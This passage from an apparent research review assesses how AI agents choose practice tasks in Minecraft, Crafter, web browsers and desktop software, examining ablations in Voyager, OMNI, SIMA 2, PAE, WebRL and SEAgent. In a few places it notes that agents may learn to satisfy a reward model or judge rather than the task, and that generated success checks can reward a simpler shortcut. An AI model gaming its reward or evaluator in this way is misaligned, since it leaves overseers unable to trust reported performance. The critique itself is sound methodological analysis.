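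Kanitscheider and colleagues' learning-progress curriculum found a workable order of tasks in Minecraft without a language model, but it took weeks of training. Wang and colleagues fairly object that this method is limited to items people have listed in advance. GPT-4 can plausibly provide a usable order immediately, without a list or training. The random-curriculum ablation can't separate the effect of GPT-4's judgment of difficulty from that of its preference for novelty, whereas OMNI handles the two separately.

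### Why the ten-step list was a poor comparison

The researchers' own curriculum told the agent to:

1. mine three wood logs
2. craft a crafting table
3. craft a wooden pickaxe
4. mine 11 cobblestones
5. craft a stone pickaxe
6. craft a furnace
7. mine three pieces of iron ore
8. smelt the iron
9. craft an iron pickaxe
10. mine a diamond

An agent that completed all ten steps would hold or use about a dozen kinds of item, plus anything it picked up on the way, so it could hardly match Voyager's 63. The list is a route to a diamond, but the researchers scored it on the variety of items collected. A fair comparison would measure how often and how quickly each version reached a diamond, but their table of tools leaves out the version with the hand-written list. Voyager made a diamond tool in only one run of three, so the version with the list could well have done better on that measure.

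People can encode a reliable route by hand. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave a Minecraft agent 40 basic skills and 183 combined ones, all prepared in advance. Each combined skill checks its own prerequisites, so the program for mining a diamond first makes an iron pickaxe if the agent lacks one. In 120 trials with this library, the agent obtained a diamond within ten minutes 92.5% of the time and within fifteen minutes every time. The two projects measured different things, so these rates can't be used to rank them, but an agent has little need to work out its own sequence when the target is fixed and the world is well understood.

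Wang and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an automatic curriculum. Writing a good curriculum by hand takes expertise, and a fixed list can't respond to the agent's surroundings. In a desert, for example, it makes sense to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. Both reasons are sound, and the second could matter a lot in software that changes. Testing them would require a much longer handwritten curriculum that aimed for variety and included alternatives for different terrain.

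### How much GPT-4 already knew

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, argue that GPT-4's prior knowledge of Minecraft made one part of discovery trivial. They write an agent's chance of success as:

S = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the agent finds the necessary parts, R the chance that it then recognises what they can make and builds it, and E the chance that it succeeds after building it. G is the chance of succeeding by brute force. The paper applies this to the task of getting rotten flesh, which zombies drop. The agent has to see a zombie, recognise that it will drop the flesh, and kill it. R was close to 1 because GPT-4 already knew what zombies drop, which a newcomer would have had to find out.

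To study recognition without such knowledge, they built a game in which the agent has to open nine to eleven locked doors. It can search the doors for keys, or it can combine the right two kinds of fragment into a machine that produces the key to any door. Random letters replace the names of all the objects. Each model played 180 games. Larger models generally opened all the doors more often but did not always build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference came from recognition, because the larger models were generally better at collecting the parts and using the machine.

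This experiment has no curriculum, and whether the machine is worth building depends on the number of doors and kinds of fragment, so not building it isn't always a mistake. The results still weaken the case for generalising from Voyager, because they show that a more capable model is not necessarily better at noticing an opportunity that its training text never described. A closer test would be to rename Minecraft's items, change its recipes and run Voyager again.

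GPT-4 made mistakes despite its knowledge of the game. Besides the copper sword, it asked for a copper chestplate, which did not exist either. When it wrote code, it tended to use cobblestone, which doesn't burn in Minecraft, as fuel, and it sometimes called functions that the designers had not provided. Each impossible task could use up 2.5% of a run, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 proposed one.

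*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, a later study of a different system, reports that the model choosing tasks for a team combat game made up an option once per curriculum, or 5.6% of the time. The problem can be worse in real software. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) reports that an agent completed 21.3% of phone-app tasks when the proposer had only read descriptions of the apps, compared with 46.0% when the proposer had explored them.

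### Later work with Voyager and its relatives

None of the later experiments discussed here repeats the test with random tasks or the ten-step list. Cost is one likely reason. Liu and colleagues estimated that running Voyager with GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment and used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 instead.

Liu and colleagues' own ablation comes closest to repeating the finding. They removed the planner, the language model that chooses subgoals, and their agent did worse at free exploration. Because the agent's skills already handle prerequisites, the planner did less to order the tasks than GPT-4 did in Voyager, so the drop in performance might mean that choosing varied tasks helps regardless of their order. However, they don't explain what chose the agent's tasks without the planner. If nothing did, the result shows only that an agent needs some source of tasks.

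*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o in Voyager, changing the prompts as little as possible, and did not get better results. The agent took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 for the original Voyager. It made an iron pickaxe within the 30-iteration limit in two of three runs. Adding screenshots made no clear difference. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4 better than GPT-4o, but some of the gap could be chance because each version had only three runs.

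They then rewrote the curriculum prompt so that GPT-4o would propose buildings. Over 12 runs of 50 iterations, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures, while the original Voyager could not complete any. This shows that designers can redirect a proposer by editing its instructions. It is unclear whether its choices were good, because they didn't compare the proposed tasks with random or human ones.

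*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Voyager in Crafter, a simpler survival game modelled on Minecraft, using the small model GPT-5.4-mini. No method tested reached 30% of the game's 22 achievements on average. The paper also measured how often stored programs called one another, since Voyager's designers had credited much of its growth to skills that build on earlier skills. Only 0.05% of the possible links between Voyager's programs existed, compared with 15% for the paper's own method. Large libraries tend to score lower on this measure, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of programs, and Voyager's longest chains were still nearly six programs deep. Even so, much of its library seems to have consisted of separate routines for particular situations.

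These results do not show that Voyager's curriculum failed. Huang and colleagues kept the curriculum in every run, so they measured the whole system and not the contribution of self-chosen tasks. They also changed the rules so that the agent could not return to the same situation and try again, and they could not afford to test the most capable models.

*EvolvingAgent* (2025) describes a Minecraft agent that selects which of its past subtasks to learn from. Over ten runs, this selection raised success on iron tasks from 31.6% to 34.6% and on diamond tasks from 3.5% to 5.1%. Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Selecting individual experiences within those subtasks helped more, raising success to 39.6% on iron and 8.9% on diamond. Because the agent was reviewing work it had already done, we can learn little from these figures about inventing the next task.

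What the proposer can observe also matters. In the team combat game, researchers compared a model that watched the agents play with one that received only text. On one map, the agents won only about 10% of games because time kept running out. The model that watched could see them retreating and attacking skilfully, so it kept them on that map, and their win rate rose to about 50%. In one run, the text-only model moved its agents from an even fight to one where they were outnumbered, and it kept returning to that map without identifying why they failed. This is an example, not a measured average, but it suggests that a record of wins and losses can be too little information for choosing a good next task.

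The 93% figure therefore still depends on the original 2023 experiments. They give strong evidence that attempting tasks in a feasible order matters when many tasks have prerequisites, and reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could produce such an order for a game covered in its training data.

### What Minecraft supplies free of charge

Minecraft's sequence of prerequisites is the same in every world, and players have documented it thoroughly. In a spreadsheet program, by contrast, a beginner can open almost any menu, and learning to draw a chart doesn't unlock the ability to reconcile accounts. Where other software does have prerequisites, such as approving a supplier before paying an invoice, they may be specific to one company and unknown to the model.

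The game's inventory also shows when a task has succeeded. If the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it has completed the task, and if rotten flesh appears, it has killed a zombie. GPT-4 could misread this evidence, but it rarely had to interpret a picture or judge quality. The evidence was less clear in Smyth and Suglia's building tests, where the verifier looked at screenshots. It passed 20 of 50 attempts, and 2 of those 20 had actually failed. Both were pyramids, out of only four pyramids it accepted. Websites require such judgements far more often than Minecraft does.

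Voyager made the game easier still by giving the agent ready-made commands to mine, craft, smelt and fight, so that GPT-4 did not have to control each movement. It also added messages that explain failures precisely. For example, an agent that tries to make an iron chestplate too early is told that it needs seven more iron ingots. A business program may just grey out a button without any explanation.

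Voyager's overall goal stayed the same throughout a run, so each practice task could help with later ones. Huang and colleagues left Voyager out of two of their three test environments because the assigned goals there changed from one episode to the next, which would have left its curriculum with no fixed goal to work toward. An office assistant that receives a different request every hour has much the same problem, unless its designers can describe in advance the range of work it should prepare for.

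Failure in Minecraft harms nobody and sets the agent back very little. When Voyager's agent died, it came back to life nearby with its inventory intact. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent can't undo its actions and try again in customer service or high-frequency trading. An agent may learn from issuing the wrong refund, but the customer has still received it.

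## Game experiments on choosing tasks that are learnable and interesting

Unlike Voyager, OMNI calculates difficulty with a formula and uses a language model only to judge which tasks are interesting, so Zhang and colleagues could remove that judgement and measure its effect. In their main experiment, agents learned about 50% more tasks with the judgement than without it. This is the cleanest evidence from games that considering interest adds something beyond considering difficulty. However, the researchers had filled the task list with dull tasks, and their prompt showed the model what to count as dull.

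### How OMNI weighs a task

OMNI's main version trains one agent by reinforcement learning on a fixed list of tasks. It periodically tests the agent on every task and updates each task's learning progress, which is the recent change in its solve rate. The calculation uses the two running averages from Kanitscheider and colleagues' curriculum but adds a correction for luck. If an agent acting at random solves a task 40% of the time and the trained agent solves it 70% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. This correction improved the learning-progress curriculum in a separate test, so the main baseline in OMNI's experiments, which also uses it, is stronger than the earlier method.

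Before comparing the two averages, the program passes each one through a function that stretches differences at low solve rates:

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

A rise from 10% to 20% then counts as 0.19, and a rise from 80% to 90% as 0.015. Zhang and colleagues reason that a task the agent rarely solves is more likely to be new to it and gives it fewer successes to learn from. Tasks with more progress get a higher sampling weight, so the program chooses them more often.

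A language model then divides the list into interesting and boring tasks. The program puts the task with the highest solve rate in the interesting group, then prompts the model to judge which remaining tasks are interesting, given that the agent already does this one well. It moves the tasks that the model labels boring to the boring group and repeats the process with the unsorted task that has the highest solve rate, until every task is sorted. In Crafter, "collect wood" might come first. The model then labels collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring, and "place table" might join the interesting group next.

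Finally, the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose learning progress alone gives a weight of 0.5 to "collect 3 wood", 0.3 to "place table" and 0.2 to "make wood pickaxe". If the model labels only the first task boring, the chances of practising them become about 0.1%, 60% and 40%.

### Results with and without the interest judgement

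Zhang and colleagues compared three curricula in Crafter and ran each one ten times, for 100 million steps per run. One chose tasks uniformly at random, another used learning progress alone, and the full version added judgements from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, about which tasks were interesting. They counted a task as learned if the agent solved it at least 20% of the time. The table gives the median across runs.

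| Curriculum | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average solve rate, all 105 | Average solve rate, interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 3% | 10% |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 42% | 52% |
| Learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 56% | 78% |

They repeated the comparison in BabyAI, a grid of small rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". Chaining together up to five instructions gave 1,364 tasks, and GPT-4 judged which were interesting. The agent learned one task with uniform sampling, four with learning progress, and eight with learning progress and GPT-4's judgments combined. Adding the judgments raised the average solve rate only from 0.59% to 0.75%, so the agent still failed at nearly all the tasks.

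Adding interest as a criterion gave a statistically significant advantage in both games at all four points the researchers checked. The advantage also remained in a shorter test with Crafter's monsters and hunger switched back on. How to interpret it depends on how the researchers built the task lists.

### How far the task lists favoured the method

The Crafter list contained 1,128 tasks. Fifteen came from the original game, and Zhang and colleagues treated these as the interesting ones. They added 90 dull tasks that required more of the same thing, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood or making two to five stone swords. The other 1,023 stood for tasks far beyond the agent's ability, and the program recorded every attempt at them as a failure.

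This list puts each rival method at a disadvantage. Uniform sampling spends 91% of its attempts on tasks the agent can't do. Learning progress avoids those, but 86% of the feasible tasks are dull. An interest filter helps only when there are dull tasks to remove, so the size of the gain depends partly on how many the researchers included. They also tried a list with a larger share of dull tasks, but they report no test with a smaller share.

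The agent trained with the filter also learned more of the dull tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, even though it hardly practised them. Collecting three pieces of iron takes little skill beyond collecting one, so an agent that masters the basic task can do many of the variants with little extra practice. An agent that uses learning progress alone keeps returning to variants of easy tasks and reaches iron later.

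The prompt is a bigger problem for the claim that GPT-3 supplied a human sense of interest. It included three worked examples, all of which marked repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. In one, the agent can collect wood, and the sample answers for collecting one, two or three pieces are "False". The dull tasks in the experiment followed exactly this pattern, so GPT-3 only had to extend it. The BabyAI prompt likewise included the rule that recombinations of familiar instructions are not interesting, and every long task in BabyAI combines the same four kinds of instruction. A short program could have applied that rule without a language model.

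To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar wordings end up close together. A program grouped similar descriptions and treated tasks in the same group as an already chosen one as boring. On the original Crafter list, the results did not differ significantly from GPT-3's. The main result therefore supports removing near-duplicates, and a simple measure of similarity was enough to find them.

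GPT-3 did better when the duplicates were harder to recognise. The researchers added all 105 pairs of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and counted the pairs as dull too. In runs of 30 million steps, the agent learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks with GPT-3's judgements and nine with learning progress alone. Its average solve rate on the 15 tasks was 59% with GPT-3 and 40% without. The embedding method did significantly worse than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it overrates the novelty of "collect wood and stone" because the sentence is longer, whereas "collect coal" looks almost the same as "collect wood" but requires a new skill. The worked examples printed for Crafter contain no combined tasks, so GPT-3's judgements in this test probably depended more on its training.

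An agent practising in a spreadsheet would face both problems. A simple similarity check could reject the tenth request to colour a row of cells, but recognising that a long task only combines two skills the agent already has takes some understanding of the work.

### When the model misunderstands the learner

In another version of the Crafter test, the task list included synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 marked them as boring, as most people would. But the agent was a small network trained from scratch, with no knowledge of English. It received each task as a set of words, so "gather wood" was as unfamiliar as a new task, and the agent had to learn by practising that the two phrases meant the same thing.

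The researchers counted 90 tasks on this list as interesting and 540 as dull. With GPT-3's judgements, the agent learned 307 of the 630 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. The researchers then added to the prompt that the agent did not understand language and treated synonyms as different tasks. GPT-3's answers changed, and the agent learned 393 tasks.

A model can therefore judge the tasks sensibly and still misjudge what the agent needs to practise. The researchers could investigate because they had written a correct set of answers and saw that OMNI fell short of it. An unfamiliar business program would have no such answers. Showing the model the agent's solve rates is a partial remedy. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 identified that the agent did much better on some wordings than on others and revised their judgements.

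### Letting the model write the tasks

A fixed list can't contain every task worth practising. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of OMNI in which GPT-4 invents tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and writes the code that checks success. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Over ten runs, the median agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with two when tasks were generated randomly and selected by learning progress, and none with uniform sampling. In this test, a task counted as learned only if the agent solved it more than 60% of the time.

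This comparison has the same weakness as Voyager's comparison with a random curriculum. The random tasks could require up to ten steps in a row, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread, so most were far too hard. The researchers asked GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, but didn't test a version that asked only for learnable ones. They also tested each agent only on the tasks its own curriculum had produced. The result shows that GPT-4 proposed more achievable tasks than a random generator, but it can't isolate the effect of asking for interesting ones.

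In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) went further and had a language model write whole environments for a simulated robot. Their program keeps an archive of tasks the robot has learned or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves the most similar entries, and gives them to the model, which describes a new task in words. Another call turns the description into code for a physics simulator, including the layout, the reward and a test for success. If the code fails to run, the model is given the error message and has up to five attempts to repair it.

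Before training starts, another model call compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. Faldor and colleagues added this second check because the model sees only part of the archive when it proposes a task, and because models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones. The robot then practises any task that passes, starting from the stored controller for the most similar task it has mastered. If the robot fails, the model can revise the task, for example by removing obstacles. After a set number of failures, the task goes into the archive as a failure, where it can guide later proposals.

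In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box. The robot learned 16 tasks in this run and failed six. The second interest check rejected only one task, so any effect of interest in this run must have come mostly from the wording of the original request.

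### What the OMNI-EPIC ablations measured

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one without an archive and one without the interest judgement. For the latter, they removed the word "interesting" and similar requests from the prompt and skipped the second check. They call this version "Learning Progress Only", although no version calculates learning progress from solve rates. The model just reads the record of successes and failures.

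To measure variety, the researchers used an embedding model to place every generated task on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into squares, and counted how many contained a task. The full system filled more squares than either reduced version. The researchers did not train a robot for this test and assumed that it could learn every task. They ran each version only three times. Even if all three runs of one version beat all three of another, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.10, so the reported significance (p < 0.05) probably relies on an approximation that is unreliable for such small samples.

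The other measure used five runs with real training. It counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier tasks. The full system scored significantly higher on this measure too. But it had already used a language model to request interesting tasks and reject dull ones, which gave it an advantage on a score that depends partly on a language model's ratings. Ratings from people who didn't know which system had produced each task would have been a more independent test.

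Neither measure shows that the robot became more capable overall. It learned a separate controller for each task, and Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence of generalisation across tasks. OMNI's original experiment in Crafter gives stronger evidence of overall capability, because a single agent learned all the tasks and the researchers tested every version on the same list of tasks.

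When tasks are written as code, the code also may not match the description. Faldor and colleagues print the program for one generated task, in which a robot must clear a construction site by picking up debris and placing it in the correct bins. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it then touches the solid block representing the bin. A robot could complete the task by pushing debris against three blocks, so training would reward something simpler than the interesting sorting and carrying exercise in the description.

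### Whether models and people agree about interest

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as using "human notions of interestingness", but they did not ask a group of people to rate the tasks. They compared the language model with an "oracle", a fixed rule they wrote themselves. In Crafter, the rule marks the 15 original tasks as interesting. In BabyAI, it accepts only tasks with one instruction, on the grounds that the agent should learn those first.

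Agents trained with the language model did almost as well as agents trained with the oracle, which suggests that a designer can hand this work to a model. But in these games a short handwritten rule was just as good. The model's advantage would come in settings where nobody can write the rule, and those settings have no oracle to compare it with.

OMNI-EPIC includes a study with 50 participants, but it tested whether they agreed with the automatic check about whether the robot had completed a task. They agreed 72.7% of the time. How good that is depends on the mix of successes and failures they saw. In the run described above, the check passed 16 of the 22 tasks the robot attempted. If participants saw the same mix, someone who always answered "success" would also have agreed with the check 72.7% of the time.

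To measure how well a model agrees with people about which tasks are interesting, researchers could show people what an agent can already do and ask which of two tasks it should learn next. Several people would need to judge each pair, because people disagree and a model can't be expected to match them all. For office software, the participants should include those who do the work. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by training the model on human ratings and updating it as people find faults in its judgements. That would also let designers adapt it to a particular field.

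### Predicting progress instead of measuring it

OMNI measures learning progress by repeatedly testing the agent on its list of tasks. This is practical in a fast game with about a hundred feasible tasks, but much less so if an agent can receive thousands of tasks in ordinary language. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language-model agent to predict its own solve rates.

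Their predictor is a separately trained copy of the agent's language model with a small network on top. It estimates the agent's chance of succeeding at a task and learns from the results of recent attempts. The program also saves older versions of the predictor. If the current version gives a task a 70% chance and an older one gives it 40%, the estimated learning progress is 0.3. The agent practises tasks in proportion to their estimated learning progress, but some are chosen at random instead. The random share falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%.

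The predictor's main advantage is that it can generalise between tasks with similar meanings. In a spreadsheet program, for example, an agent that improves at sorting by date has probably also improved at sorting by price. A method that updates its estimate only for the task just practised would miss the improvement in sorting by price. Researchers have often handled this by grouping related tasks by hand, which takes expertise and assumes that progress in one group never helps in another.

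Gaven and colleagues compared their method with four ways of measuring progress directly in Little-Zoo, a text game they designed. They report that only their method let the agent master every task without task groups prepared by experts, and that its estimates were comparable to those of a method that had such groups. The predictor performed poorly when they kept its language model fixed, so it had to learn from the agent's results rather than rely on general knowledge of language alone. Little-Zoo suits this approach because its tasks belong to hidden families based on common sense. Real software may have less regular families, and two commands with similar names can behave differently.

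Even with a better estimate of its learning progress, an agent would still need to judge which tasks are interesting. Zhang and colleagues retested their agent directly, so their measurements already included improvement that carried over from one task to another, but the agent still spent much of its time on dull variants. Predicting learning progress would mainly make it more practical to use where each attempt is slow.

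### SIMA 2's practice in unfamiliar games

In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind describes an agent that works much more like one using desktop software, because it sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. The team first trained the agent, a Gemini model, mainly on recordings of people playing other games. It can then practise in a new game without further human demonstrations.

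Two more Gemini models run this practice. A task setter uses the current situation to choose an instruction the agent can probably carry out. A reward model then scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small sample. The agent trains on its own scored attempts and tries again.

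The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of the agent's earlier training. In the clearest before-and-after comparison, the agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a building's menu. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. However, the same reward model scored both the training and the final results, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning to do what that model scores highly. The penalty for unnecessary actions may also have lowered the scores of people who completed a task but wandered on the way.

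The team used a fixed list of tasks in that comparison, without the task setter, to separate improvement at known tasks from the choice of new ones. The large gain therefore shows that an agent can learn from attempts scored by a model, even when people choose the tasks.

In a second experiment in ASKA, the task setter did choose the tasks. The team told it to focus on skills that help a player advance, including gathering, crafting, building and using menus, and gave it evaluation results so it could return to the agent's weak points. For example, the agent had struggled with the crafting menu but learned to use it after the task setter assigned more practice. When a person then guided the trained agent through the game with instructions, it got much further than it had before practising and built a shelter within an hour. This result is more convincing than a score from the reward model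 because the game determines whether the agent can build the shelter.

The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, to test whether practice carried over to new places. The agent trained on tasks in realistic city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then attempted tasks in natural landscapes it had not practised in. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the new ones. Most tasks involved navigating to something, and the team had divided them into training and test sets beforehand. So this too is better evidence for learning from scored attempts than for letting a model choose its own tasks.

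The main text of *SIMA 2* reports no ablation of the task setter. A suitable ablation would keep the agent, the reward model and the amount of practice in ASKA the same, but take the tasks from a human-written list or choose them at random from feasible ones. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the agent built its shelter simply because it had practised in ASKA, regardless of how its tasks were chosen.

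## Controlled experiments on websites and desktop software

Researchers working with websites and desktop software have trained the same agent twice, once with a task proposer that responds to the agent's results and once with one that doesn't. No such comparison exists for SIMA 2. Agents trained with the responsive proposer scored 2.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher, but they made more than half of their progress without it. None of these experiments includes a matched run on human-written tasks, so they don't show whether a model's tasks are as good as a person's.

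All of these systems retrain the model, so the results leave Voyager's skill library untested.

### Practice based on a website's name

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests one of the simplest versions of the loop. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet receives the name of a website and writes tasks that people might want done there. The agent attempts each task in a real browser, in at most ten steps. It sees screenshots in which every link and text box has a number, and it acts by giving a number and an action, such as clicking or typing. Claude 3 Sonnet then looks at the last three screenshots and the agent's answer and marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. The agent is trained to imitate its own reasoning and actions from the attempts that passed. Claude 3 Sonnet isn't shown the agent's results when it writes tasks, so the tasks don't adapt to the agent's progress.

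The main agent was LLaVa-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It originally scored 0% on both benchmarks, which would have left it with almost no successes to imitate. The researchers therefore first trained it on demonstrations that Claude 3 Sonnet had produced on 85 other websites. The gains below are in addition to those from this initial training.

| Test | After demonstrations | After self-proposed practice |
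|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager: 557 tasks on 13 live websites | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| WebArena Easy: 208 tasks on local copies of three websites | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| 500 tasks on 85 websites where the agent had not practised | 9.1% | 16.3% |

The agent gained 7.2 points on the unfamiliar websites and 7.4 on WebVoyager, so it seems to have learned general browsing skills and not just the layout of particular pages. In one example, it could not find a link to the page it needed on GitHub, so it used Google to get there. Its rate of answers unsupported by the page fell from 37% to 23%. A version with 34 billion parameters also improved, from 22.2% to 33.0% on WebVoyager.

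The WebArena Easy result is the most reliable of these because programs check whether the agent succeeded. On WebVoyager, Claude 3 Sonnet judged the agent's work in both training and testing, so an agent that had learned what this judge tends to accept would score higher even if it had not improved at the tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet also wrote the 500 tasks for the unfamiliar websites, and they may resemble the practice tasks more closely than real requests would.

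To check whether the agent was just absorbing the abilities of a stronger model, Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude with Qwen2VL-7B, a small open model, as both proposer and judge. Qwen2VL-7B solved only 7.5% of WebArena Easy when it acted as the agent, but practising with its tasks and verdicts still raised the learner from 18.0% to 23.1%. They explain this by saying that it is easier to think of something to buy, or to see that it is in the basket, than to find it on the website. Because the experiment changed the proposer and the judge together, we can't tell from it in which role a weak model does less harm. The first round of demonstrations also still came from Claude.

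A website's name sometimes gives the proposer too little information to set feasible tasks. For OpenStreetMap, a public map, the proposer asked for the nearest cinema and its current showtimes, which the site doesn't list. Giving the proposer ten screenshots per website raised success on the map tasks from 19.5% to 21.7%, or about two more tasks out of 108. Impossible tasks probably did little harm because the agent imitated only attempts that the judge passed. If the judge correctly fails an attempt at an impossible task, the agent loses time but doesn't learn anything wrong.

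Success in practice did not reliably predict success on the tests. One version of the agent, trained to act without first writing out its reasoning, got better at the proposed tasks but did much worse than the full version on tasks written by people. Solve rates in practice would not have shown most of that difference.

PAE shows that practicing on self-proposed tasks can improve an agent's performance on human-written tests, even if the proposer knows little about the site. It is still unknown whether the same number of human-written practice tasks would have helped more.

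### Turning failures into new tasks

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) based the tasks on the agent's results. The existing training set for their websites had about 1,000 instructions with worked solutions, which they considered far too few. They therefore trained the agent in phases, and in each phase a language model wrote variations on instructions that the agent had failed in the previous phase.

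Two filters then remove unsuitable tasks. The first is a critic, a network trained to predict the agent's chance of success from the instruction and the starting page. The program keeps tasks with a predicted chance of 0.05 to 0.75. For the second filter, the researchers reviewed generated tasks by hand, noted which ones the websites could not support, and wrote a prompt that has GPT-4o reject similar tasks. People still contributed to the curriculum, though they didn't have to check every task.

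The critic judges tasks before the agent has tried them, which avoids repeated attempts in a slow browser, but its predictions can be wrong. The band includes harder tasks than the 0.3 to 0.7 band that Xue and colleagues use. At a true solve rate of 0.05, an agent needs 20 attempts on average for one success. This is probably less of a problem for WebRL than for most systems because it saves successful attempts and trains on them again.

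The program reuses only saved actions to which the current model assigns a probability between 0.5 and 0.95, leaving out those it has already mastered and those it is still too unlikely to take. Qi and colleagues report that this selection improved performance. Their result is evidence that moderate difficulty helps when choosing which past successes to review, but it isn't evidence about which new tasks to attempt. The training algorithm also limits how far the model can change from its previous version in each phase, so that learning new tasks doesn't erase old skills.

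The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of five websites, including a discussion forum, an online shop and a code-hosting site. The success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 4.8% (8 tasks) to 42.4% (70 tasks). Another open model, GLM-4-9B, rose from 6.1% to 43%, and a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters reached 49.1%.

These are the largest gains in this group, but they cannot be attributed to the new tasks alone. The starting score is that of a general chat model, and the final score also reflects the trained judge, the reuse of successes and the limit on forgetting. The agent also practised on the same five websites used in the test. Zhou and colleagues point out that WebRL leaves it unclear how well the skills carry over to unseen tasks and websites, which they set out to measure in their own experiment.

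### Learning a desktop program

SEAgent keeps a written guidebook that grows with practice, as Voyager's skill library does. The proposer uses the guidebook to write tasks, but the agent doesn't retrieve skills from it.

Sun and colleagues tested SEAgent on five programs from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop. They started with UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate software from screenshots, and raised its success rate from 11.3% to 34.5%. Safety tests would be needed to check whether the trained agent is still as cautious as the original, since the success rate doesn't measure this.

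Their best result depended on the order in which the agent trained on the programs. Training one agent on all five at once gave 30.6%, and training a separate specialist for each gave 32.2%. They reached 34.5% by training the specialists first, having a single model imitate the specialists' successful attempts, and then letting that model practise in all the programs. People therefore chose the sequence of programs, while the sequence of tasks was automatic. All three versions used the same method of proposing tasks, so the comparison doesn't test that method.

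During training, a judge reads the whole attempt and marks each action as right or wrong. The agent earns reward for choosing the same kind of action as one marked right, and earns more if its click lands near the approved position or its typed text resembles the approved text. A separate term pushes it away from actions marked wrong. The agent can therefore learn from an attempt that fails at the last step, which matters when successes are rare, but how well this works depends on how accurately the judge marks the actions.

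Xue and colleagues reward only the outcome and put more effort into adjusting the tasks. Before training, GPT-5 writes elementary tasks that cover common actions in the program. The agent attempts them without learning from them, and the results guide the first round of practice. After that, GPT-5 adjusts the tasks according to the agent's solve rates. It makes tasks harder when the rate is above 0.7 and isolates single skills when it is below 0.3. In between, it keeps the core skill but changes the situation, for example by asking for a chart of different data.

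People checked 144 of the generated tasks and found 94% valid. The other eight were ambiguous, left out necessary information or needed a function the program lacks. This is a higher success rate than the examples of copper swords and cinema showtimes would suggest, probably because GPT-5 worked from screenshots of the actual program and its documents.

The researchers trained two base models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, separately in each of six programs, including KAlgebra for mathematics, Celestia for viewing the night sky, and Thunderbird for email.

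| Program | Test tasks | UI-TARS before and after | Qwen3-VL before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 107 | 31.1% → 40.7% | 27.0% → 39.2% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 107 | 6.5% → 9.0% | 15.3% → 24.2% |
| Writer (documents) | 83 | 15.7% → 22.5% | 18.9% → 30.1% |
| Thunderbird | 15 | 35.5% → 57.8% | 51.1% → 80.0% |
| KAlgebra | 31 | 10.8% → 28.0% | 9.7% → 26.9% |
| Celestia | 33 | 17.2% → 24.2% | 10.1% → 18.2% |

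Every agent improved in the program it practised in, by between 3 and 29 points. The largest gain, 29 points in Thunderbird, amounts to about four of the 15 tasks. Much of that gain may not have required practice with email, since Qwen3-VL rose from 51.1% to 64.5% in Thunderbird after practising only in Impress, and to 68.9% after practising only in Writer. As with PAE, the agents evidently learned something about operating software in general.

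The experiments on KAlgebra and Celestia partly test whether a proposer can work without the familiarity that GPT-4 had with Minecraft. Xue and colleagues chose these niche programs because UI-TARS had probably not seen them in training, and both agents improved. But both programs are public and have published documentation, so GPT-5 may have known a lot about them.

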